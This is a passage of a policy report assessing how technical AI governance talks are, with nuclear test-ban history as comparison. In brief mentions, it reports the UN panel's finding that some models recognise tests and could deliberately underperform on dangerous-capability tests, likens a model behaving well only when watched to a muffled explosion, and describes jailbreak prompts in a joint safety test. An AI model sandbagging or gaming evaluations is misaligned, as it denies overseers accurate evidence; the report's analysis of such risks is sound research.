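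Both institutes have since changed their names, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the two bodies had searched for weaknesses in their systems, so the work continued after the change of American president. In June 2026, according to the Asia Society briefing, administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the American institute, to pause publication of its evaluation reports while they put the new executive order into effect. Outsiders may therefore see less of the allied testing, which could score lower as a result even if it becomes more thorough.

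### Officialdom or rivalry?

The British example suggests that officials can be specific, though rivalry would plausibly make them vaguer. American and British officials already shared intelligence, and neither government expected the other to use a test result against it. Edelman, from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on these issues, and that dialogue between them depends on mutual interest instead.

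The comparison is imperfect, however, because the United States and China lack matching institutions as well as trust. The United States and Britain each had an institute with staff who could run tests, and two American companies volunteered their models. Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, it would still be unclear which Chinese body should be CAISI's counterpart.

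Rivalry is a good reason for the two governments not to exchange hacking tests, which could help an adversary, but a poor reason not to compare definitions. Most of what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams put in their first glossaries came from documents that their governments had already published, so officials could have done the same without revealing anything.

The simplest explanation for the limited technical detail in official talks may be lack of time. The talks have consisted of one meeting in Geneva, part of a weekend in New York and some conversations between presidents. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams first met in 2019 and did not discuss their first six terms until 2024, so the official channel is hardly late by comparison.

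Even rival governments can negotiate in technical detail. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on elaborate inspection procedures in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when each still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. They needed those procedures because they had agreed to destroy the missiles and neither trusted the other to do it. The United States and China have made no commitments to each other on AI that would require inspections.

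Distrust is therefore probably the main reason the two governments have not shared tests, while the missing definitions have more to do with how rarely they have met and whom they sent. If CAISI and a Chinese counterpart met several times and still could not publish what each means by "frontier model" or "serious incident", rivalry would start to look like the better explanation for the missing definitions too.

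## How technical are multilateral AI forums?

Ministers and diplomats at multilateral AI meetings rarely discuss more than principles. But governments have also set up expert bodies, and one of them, a network of national AI safety institutes, has published more technical detail than any unofficial dialogue on AI. The common complaint that multilateral processes are vague applies much more to the speeches and declarations than to the experts' work.

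| Forum | Who does the work | Score out of five | Closest it came to another marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | Diplomats, ministers and invited speakers | 1 (definitions) | A proposal for compatible incident reporting |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Ministers and leaders | 1 (definitions) | A promise to work on risk thresholds |
| UN Scientific Panel, July 2026 report | 40 independent experts | 1 (definitions) | An account of why current tests fail |
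| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Over 100 independent experts | 1 (definitions) | A review of research on testing |
| AI safety institutes' multilingual test, 2025 | Government testers | 2 (definitions, test methods) | None |
| UN autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | Diplomats, lawyers and military experts | 1 (definitions) | Draft limits on targets, area and duration, without figures |

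The scores make these forums look more alike than they are, because a remark in a three-minute speech gets the same point as a definition that governments have argued over for ten years. The UN also publishes transcripts online, which gives the Global Dialogue an advantage over private talks.

### Three minutes each in Geneva

The UN created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel to inform it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) give the Dialogue up to two days a year to cover seven subjects, ranging from safety to open-source software, and exclude military AI. Governments meet there to discuss cooperation and share good practice, not to negotiate rules.

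CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people to Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. If every delegation had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours. The organisers saved time by running some discussions in parallel. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* schedules the discussions of AI's opportunities and of the divides between countries for the same two hours, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

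The session on safe AI lasted almost three hours, but the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that speakers had little time to explain anything. Panellists had three minutes each. A member of the UN's scientific panel was starting to say who suffers most from the lack of common rules when the moderator told her she had five seconds left. Speakers from the floor were timed, and their microphones switched off automatically. The Universal Postal Union's representative was cut off as he was about to describe what postal services had done about automated decisions. Halfway through, the facilitators asked everybody to find a stranger and discuss priorities for four minutes, which may have been the best chance for a real exchange.

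Even so, a few speakers were specific. An adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates pointed out that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". The EU classifies risk largely by how people use a system, the United States relies mostly on voluntary rules for particular sectors, and some other countries require developers to register their algorithms. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that "transparency" under an ISO standard means that a developer can explain how a model works, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. His company had tried to match up the different rules with an AI model, but this produced only a rough first draft, because the rules differ in detailed provisions several levels below the headings.

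The Dialogue gets its point for these remarks, but that score is generous because they came from individuals comparing other people's rules, and nobody had time to reply.

The official output is a summary by the meeting's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it identifies four areas of emerging agreement: AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; deep divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments, if any, would disagree with these. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and AI that makes chemical,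 biological or nuclear threats worse, but none of these is among the four areas.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who met later that month under the Chatham House Rule were divided about the result. Several viewed it positively, while others found the discussion abstract. Both views seem reasonable, because they were discussing a first meeting, and a gathering with an audience of 3,000 is poorly suited to designing a test.

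### The most specific sentence at each summit

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The Bletchley declaration refers to AI's "enormous global opportunities" and to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski (2025) argued in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this pairing of promise and danger is typical of multilateral texts on AI, whichever organisation produces them.

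The declaration's most specific sentence defines "frontier" AI as, roughly, highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. The summits earn their point for this definition. The United States and China both endorsed it almost three years before an observer predicted that they would start their new talks by trying to define a frontier model.

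They would still have had something to discuss, because "today" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, many models now qualify, probably including some that run on a good laptop. If it means the day someone applies the definition, only a handful of leading models qualify. A rule that developers must test frontier models before release would cover far more companies under the first reading.

Ministers came closest to setting a threshold in a statement issued in Seoul in May 2024, which China did not sign. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and they promised to work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit. They did not say how much help is meaningful. Repeating a textbook presumably would not count and correcting a terrorist's failed experiment presumably would, but most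 of the difficult cases lie in between.

The thresholds did not appear in the Paris statement of February 2025. The French hosts had widened the subject to include jobs, investment and the environment, and the statement's most specific passage was about an observatory for AI's energy use. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later, the New Delhi summit declaration referred to a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The collection might eventually include test methods, but the declaration does not describe any.

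The text that came nearest to setting a threshold did not include China, and the summits then dropped the subject without settling it. A promise to do technical work can easily lapse when each host chooses a new theme and no permanent staff continue the work between summits.

### Experts with an official mandate

The UN's scientific panel is an official body, but its members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for governments. In that respect it resembles a Track 2 dialogue more than the diplomatic meeting it advises. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members, who include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer.

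In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) went into far more detail about testing than the diplomats did. It explained, among other things, that:

- companies largely design the tests that others use to judge them, and government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share
- a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training
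- some models recognise when somebody is testing them, and could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities
- tests for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are underdeveloped

The panel also described how quickly a test can become too easy. The CyberGym benchmark has 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce known software flaws. The best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

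The report earns a point for definitions because, for example, it defines deception by an AI system and distinguishes models whose weights are merely available from those that outsiders can reproduce or help to develop. It earns no point for test methods because the panel was describing other people's tests. As in the Singapore Consensus, "verification" in the report means checking AI systems, not governments' promises.

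The panel's report contains no threshold at which a regulator should act, and the panel's mandate makes one unlikely. The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy "but non-prescriptive", and a threshold that triggers an obligation would be prescriptive. The panel noted that some companies now hold back models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, and that nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds, but it could not say where they should be set. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, also chose to make no recommendations, and argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

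This restraint has a drawback, but it probably helps keep Americans, Chinese and Russians on the same panel. The report's breadth is harder to defend on technical grounds. The members wrote it in about three months and covered seven areas, including farming and education, which left only a few pages for evaluation.

The other large scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), is narrower. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the review, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the latest edition. The more than 100 experts who contributed, rather than the governments, had the final say over its content. Its lead writer told the Geneva session that the UN's report takes a more holistic view, while this one "goes deep on frontier risks from general-purpose systems". The lead writer also summarised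 its verdict on current methods for anticipating, measuring and reducing harm as "nascent".

The review also scores one because it defines its terms. An official could learn from it which kinds of test exist and why they are unreliable, but not how to run them.

### One joint test in ten languages

Several countries set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 these institutes formed an international network, which Britain chaired in 2026. Its members have run a series of joint tests. Like the American and British institutes that tested Claude and o1 together, they had to agree among themselves on tasks and how to mark the answers.

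In the 2025 multilingual exercise, for example, Singapore's institute led testers from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain in checking whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

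The testers compiled more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Each country focused on particular languages but used the common method. Both an AI model and human reviewers then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

The main difficulties with method were translation and marking. A literal translation can miss the dangers that matter locally. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed, for instance, that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might involve mobile money platforms. Testers who used a Kiswahili prompt about forging cheques would therefore learn little about how well a model protects Kenyans from fraud.

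The AI judge and the human reviewers also disagreed, and the judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. Reviewers may disagree with one another too. For example, if a model declines to explain how to unlock a stolen phone but then mentions the kind of shop that does it, one reviewer might count this as a refusal and another as help. The participants concluded that future tests would need translations adapted to local culture, more thorough checks of the instructions given to the AI judge, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

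The testers found that the models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. A company that tests only in English can therefore misjudge how safe its model is for people who use other languages. Both models are now old, but the lessons about marking apply to newer ones.

This exercise scores two points, one for settling on five categories of harm and one for a test that others could repeat. That is the highest score of any official or unofficial AI forum examined so far. It scores nothing for thresholds because no result obliged either developer to act. The network later used a similar approach to test whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or create cybersecurity risks.

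Qinghua Lu, an Australian researcher on the UN's panel, told the Geneva session that the multilingual test had produced richer evidence than any country could have produced alone. China's absence from the test was a large gap, although the testers covered Mandarin. The exercise shows that officials from many countries can work at this level of detail, but it does not show that rivals can.

### Autonomous weapons: years of detail, no commitment

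Rivals do attend the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Governments began discussing the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, and a group of governmental experts has met regularly since 2017. Diplomats, lawyers and military officers take part. The unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua glossary took the Chinese list of "unacceptable" weapons from these official talks.

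The expert group's working text describes an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human intervening in those tasks. It also contains draft measures to control such weapons, such as limits on the types of target, the area and how long a weapon may operate. The text gives no figures for these limits, so an army could comply by letting a drone search one valley for ten minutes, or perhaps a whole coastline for a week.

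By autumn 2026 many governments thought the text was ready for negotiation. Seven countries proposed 25 days of talks and a draft treaty in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Peruvian ambassador responsible for the issue then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

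Three weeks later, the treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Early on 21 November, after an all-night session, they settled for asking the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, the Guardian reported, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The experts have two years to draft it.

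Journalists disagreed about whether to call this progress. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as an opening but also reported that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed the shortfall on American and Russian opposition. Both descriptions fit, because governments moved from discussing rules to drafting them but left open whether the rules will be binding.

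More technical work would probably not have changed the outcome, because the experts had already spent years on definitions and the reluctant governments objected to being bound, not to the wording. The talks show that governments do not always commit once experts have sorted out the details. The work may still be useful, since negotiators will have a draft to start from if the United States or Russia changes its mind.

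### Why the political texts are so thin

The obvious explanation for the vague wording is the need for consensus. When 128 governments must all agree, any one of them can block a sentence it dislikes, and vague wording is the easiest way to get its agreement. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons easily won a vote in October, but in November they needed every government to agree.

But this cannot explain the summary of the Global Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the co-chairs write it and governments do not negotiate it, which reduces its political weight. The co-chairs were free to list the different meanings of "high-risk AI", or to report that countries disagreed about thresholds. They may have kept the summary general to avoid upsetting governments whose support the Dialogue needs. They also had to summarise thousands of people's views on a very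 wide agenda, and any sentence that covers all those views is bound to be general.

Governments also come for different reasons. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Better experts could not resolve this difference, because a country with few data centres and no AI laboratory has good reason to care more about access to computing power than about how to test somebody else's model for deception.

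Such a country may also have nobody who could judge a technical proposal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in the major discussions of AI governance. It added that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up. If a rich country proposes that regulators must approve any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, a ministry without engineers cannot tell whether that threshold would catch dangerous models or mainly keep its own country's companies out of the market, so it is sensible for the ministry to refuse. Pakistan's delegate made the general point in Geneva that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess."

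Governments do not agree on what they are trying to prevent. Diplomats and experts who met in New York in February 2026 said a major gap was the lack of shared definitions of "harm", of safety thresholds and of evaluation methods, according to *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of the meeting. In Geneva, for example, Latvia's delegate worried about propaganda in training data and about models that work badly in a language with two million speakers. A human rights group raised faked images of war, France raised children's mental health, and the lead writer of the safety report discussed biological weapons. No single threshold could cover all of these. The safety institutes avoided this difficulty by testing for a few harms, such as violent crime, that hardly any government would defend.

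Multilateral bodies can be precise even when they have many members. The head of the World Meteorological Organization reminded the Geneva session that 193 countries and territories exchange weather data under common standards. Meteorologists have an advantage, though, because they can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. Even if an AI model refuses a dangerous request a thousand times, nobody can be sure it will refuse the next one, and countries may disagree about whether the request was dangerous.

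Some of these causes are easier to remove than others. Organisers could replace speeches with small working groups, each covering one term or test. The Dialogue's organisers had hoped to avoid "purely speech-based plenaries", according to the New York summary. In Geneva, Japanese officials described a more promising method. They and colleagues from Southeast Asia have been comparing the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code for AI developers that began in the G7, with ASEAN's framework for advanced models. They found some gaps but many more similarities. Patient officials can do this kind of work with two documents and without convening 163 delegations.

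### The case for inviting everybody

The strongest reason to put up with these meetings is that most of the world is not represented anywhere else. The best-documented unofficial dialogues involve only Americans and Chinese, and the institutes' multilingual test had one African participant. If those groups alone define what counts as a serious incident, they may leave out harms they rarely see.

The gaps can be technical as well as political. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text. Safeguards also may not fit the way people in poorer countries use AI. An American and a Chinese expert could agree on an excellent test that misses both problems. Latvia, which would not be invited to a US-China dialogue, made two specific requests in Geneva, for open benchmarks that reflect different languages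 and for a way to warn other countries about poisoned training data.

A definition also carries more weight with governments that helped choose it. The OECD defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU based the definition in its AI Act on this wording, and the UN panel's description of AI follows it closely, even though China and Russia do not belong to the OECD. Unofficial experts can write equally good definitions, but they have no members who are expected to use them.

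Brazil's delegate wanted developing countries to take part "not merely as rule takers". Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* suggests how African governments might do this. They now tend to negotiate one by one with much larger powers. If they arrived at the Dialogue with a common position based on the African Union's AI strategy, they could ask others to make their rules compatible with it.

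However, experts and countries invited to speak are not always able to do so. A researcher from an Indian institute was due to speak in Geneva about incident reporting but could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out her statement. Representatives of several countries on the speakers' list, including Togo and Botswana, seem not to have been in the room when the chair called on them.

Aneja and Gupta (2026) raised a more basic objection in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They argued that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed, so the main task is to act on the evidence, and the UN has no authority to make anyone do so. They wanted the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that are already clear, and to set firmer expectations for companies and governments on those harms. This is good advice,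 though a body that includes the United States and China would struggle to agree on which harms are already clear.

The US government has limited interest in these forums. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. China is investing in its own forum, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. If countries can choose between rival forums, each can pick the one whose definitions it prefers, and any one forum's definitions will carry less authority.

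Costa Rica made a more modest proposal in Geneva. It wanted countries to work before the next Dialogue on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and test methods that work in many languages. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea, arguing that these measures are technical and that countries could build them even while the great powers are at odds. It concedes that the measures would not constrain the United States or China.

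The list covers at least two of the five markers, and it can be judged when governments meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before then, the co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas". The General Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after the May meeting.

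## What happened when unofficial experts informed arms control and military talks?

Unofficial experts have sometimes brought a technical idea to national leaders within months. Governments then mostly used it to pursue aims they already had. When those aims clashed, as they did over nuclear testing in 1963, good technical work narrowed the disagreement but did not end it.

### How ideas reach officials

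Scholars of Track 2 call the movement of ideas, wording or people into official talks "transfer". Briefings, papers and well-connected participants are the most familiar routes. Participants may also join a government or a negotiating team, and negotiators may borrow wording that experts from both sides have already tried out. Sometimes officials use an unofficial meeting to suggest an idea they do not yet want to propose officially.

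Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, studied Israeli-Palestinian dialogues and thought the most effective ways to transfer ideas to official talks were speaking directly to official negotiators or mediators and sending dialogue participants into the talks. An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem took the results to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried some of the ideas in the negotiations, but the summit failed. The transfer was more complete in the case of the 1993 Oslo accord, because unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and people linked to the Palestine Liberation Organization became the official negotiation.

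Most organisers in the study relied on inviting influential people, but had only vague notions of how those people would then influence anyone.

Participants in unofficial dialogues routinely brief their own officials in private. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* reports that each side usually expects the other's participants to do this, even when no officials attend. Founders Pledge advises donors and has supported several US-China dialogues, including $100,000 for a Brookings dialogue on AI, so it has reason to think well of them. The paper adds that during the Cold War, the Soviet government kept basic data on the military balance so secret that moderates inside the system depended on foreign contacts for it. They later used what they had learned in policy debates under Mikhail Gorbachev.

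The ties that help a dialogue reach officials can also limit what it produces. John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who helped invent this kind of dialogue in the early 1960s, thought it useless to invite officials because they would defend their positions, according to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021). In *Track 2 Dialogues* (2023), Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar call this trade-off between influence and critical thinking the "autonomy dilemma".

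If a government gives participants instructions, the meeting is no longer Track 2. Canadian Government Executive calls that backchannel diplomacy, meaning quiet official talks. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference, especially when a professor raises an idea that an official suggested informally.

### Geneva, 1958

During early efforts to ban nuclear tests, government scientists did the most detailed technical work. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts study how to detect secret tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The National Security Archive explains that it was a Track 1 meeting because the governments had agreed to sponsor it.

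The two sides prepared for different kinds of meeting. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the American delegates were three scientists, accompanied by about a dozen physicists and seismologists as advisers and three fairly junior State Department observers. The Soviet delegation included Semyen Tsarapkin, a very senior diplomat.

The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder to detect. If the radioactive debris stays buried, only seismic waves reveal the explosion, and the experts had data from just one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons.

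They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. After an earthquake, it should first move down at some of them. Western experts pointed out that a technician could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so they refused to rely on stations that the suspected country ran.

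The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. The British scientist William Penney suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan.

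Judged by the five markers, this conference would get credit for test methods and verification procedures, which is more than any US-China forum on AI has achieved in public.

The West and the Soviet side still disagreed about inspections. Somebody would have to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify, and estimates of the number of such events ranged from 20 a year (the Soviet figure) to 100 (the American one). The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

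The technical agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the Americans reported that new tests in Nevada had changed their estimates, and that the network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

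Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" when American scientists presented this theory, because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

Even a number that both governments accepted could mislead them. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that figure, though it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts apparently converted magnitude (m) into yield in kilotons (Y) with this formula:

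m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

At magnitude 4.75, it gives about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the figure at about 10 kilotons for Nevada and 2.5 for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, because rock differs from place to place. The same magnitude limit for both countries would therefore have restricted Soviet tests far more than American ones.

It would be unfair to blame the experts for all this, because only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology and politicians needed answers before seismologists had them.

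### The Pugwash black boxes

The three-power talks collapsed in January 1962. Negotiations among 18 countries began in March, and inspections were still the main obstacle. At a public discussion in Harvard's Lowell Lecture Hall that November, participants in the Pugwash conferences also said inspections were the main obstacle, according to Bevard (1962).

Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1962) described the August conference in Cambridge as small, informal and devoted to disarmament. The influential idea came from the September conference in London, where three American and three Soviet scientists suggested monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed automatic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes".

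FAS, an association of American scientists, explained that the plan would put unmanned stations in earthquake zones, with foreigners or an international body supervising the equipment and data collection. This answered the worry about switched wires, because the host country could not easily tamper with a sealed instrument. No foreign staff would have to live beside it.

An official American panel recommended unmanned stations in 1959, as a supplement to staffed ones, before Pugwash did. But Soviet scientists helped write the Pugwash version, which probably made it much easier for the Soviet government to take up.

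In November Soviet negotiators proposed automatic stations, and a few weeks later they named three possible sites. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations because Kennedy wanted them elsewhere. In January 1963 officials from the two countries exchanged possible sites and measurements of background noise. At one meeting the Soviet side handed over a list of its 73 permanent seismic stations, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Officials give very few ideas from unofficial meetings this much attention.

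Moscow first offered the boxes as a replacement for inspections, while the West saw them as an addition. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the idea worthy of "intensive development", but he also wanted a modest number of inspections and many more than two or three stations. A British minister told Parliament that the boxes could not identify every event, so inspections would still be needed (Hansard, 1962).

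The table shows what each side would accept on Soviet territory.

| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 21 staffed posts, about 20 inspections a year | 15 staffed posts, three inspections a year |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 staffed posts, 8 to 10 inspections | Three automatic stations, at first with no inspections |
| January 1963 | Perhaps as few as seven automatic stations, 8 to 10 inspections | Three automatic stations, two or three inspections |
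| Spring 1963 | Seven inspections | Three inspections |

According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in 1960 but withdrew the offer in 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

Official research probably did more than Pugwash to lower the number of inspections the West demanded. Project Vela, a Pentagon seismology programme, found that earlier estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes were far too high. By August 1962 its data suggested that there would be only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more a year in the Soviet Union. Western delegates were already saying, before the London conference met, that they would accept fewer than the 12 to 20 inspections they had previously wanted.

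By the spring of 1963 the two sides were four inspections a year apart. In a joint message, Kennedy and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan wrote that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve" and called the gap over automatic stations "fairly narrow", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Their ambassadors reportedly offered Khrushchev 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. He had just hinted that he might withdraw even his existing offer, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

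Seismologists could not have settled the remaining disagreements. Soviet leaders thought that inspectors would spy. The physicist Edward Teller told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive ban probably lacked the Senate votes it needed, even with a number of inspections that Moscow would accept.

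In July Khrushchev agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The resulting treaty did not mention stations or inspections, since each country could monitor the others from outside. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation in Moscow, never met his Soviet colleagues because his hosts said they were all away or unavailable.

The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor them to the standard the US government had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network the experts had recommended in Geneva.

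### Instruments beside the Soviet test site

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, put instruments near the main Soviet test site. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May to install three stations around Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The two organisations also planned three matching stations near the American site in Nevada. The Academy was a state institution, so the project was fully unofficial only on the American side.

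*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, reported that researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) described it as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. In October the partners agreed to link all six stations by computer to laboratories and to offices in Moscow and Washington, according to an NRDC progress note.

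The stations recorded seismic waves close to their source. Until then, regional data had come only from stations to the south, in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and waves from the test site crossed geologically active regions to reach them. In September 1987 the American and Soviet scientists also set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock. These were tests with known explosions at known places, and an official could use the results to decide where to put stations and how many to build.

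The first official change was that the Soviet government let the Americans in. The US government did not run the stations, but its National Science Foundation paid for research on the data, according to a grant summary on Grantome. In 1988 the two governments ran their own experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

The private project may have made that experiment easier by showing that foreign scientists could work near the site without causing a scandal, but the order of events does not prove it. Gorbachev had his own reasons for admitting foreigners, because he had suspended Soviet tests in 1985 and wanted to persuade the world that a ban was practical. Governments did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

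Amramina and Pilipenko believe non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. In this case, a private group achieved something officials had failed to arrange in 1963, but only because a politician allowed it.

### Why AI is harder to monitor

People who want experts to design a verification system for AI sometimes treat nuclear testing as a model. It is encouraging that scientists from rival countries worked together on a sensitive military problem, but they had several advantages that AI experts lack.

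The most important difference between nuclear testing and AI training is that an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries. In 1961, instruments in Japan and Sweden detected a three-kiloton American test in New Mexico. This allowed governments to check one another without permission, and gave experts a physical signal to argue about. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and specialised chips, and Founders Pledge notes that hardware may leave detectable footprints. But satellite images of a data centre cannot show whether it is training a dangerous model or running an online shop.

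Governments also owned the bombs, the laboratories and the test sites. When three of them signed the 1963 treaty, they could stop their own atmospheric tests by giving an order. Private companies lead the development of frontier AI, so the United States and China would each have to make companies comply with any agreement. They would have even less control over models whose weights people have already downloaded.

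A nuclear test is also a single event with a measurable yield. The experts in Geneva argued about five kilotons or 20, but they agreed on what a kiloton was. AI developers can measure the computing power used in training, but that is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it may become less reliable as training methods improve. A government should be wary of writing a compute threshold into an agreement without a way to revise it, since magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to three different yields.

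The arguments about cheating do apply to AI. Latter's cavity, meant to muffle a nuclear explosion, resembles an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. In both cases an expert can describe the trick long before anyone knows how well it works in practice, and opponents of an agreement can use it as a reason to wait. American engineers had trouble muffling a bomb even when they didn't need to hide the work. In 1962 they began planning a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, and by 1965 they had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to build it.

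### Restoring US-China military talks

China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then a White House official, helped to restore them. The American side first floated its ideas in Track 2 meetings. At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

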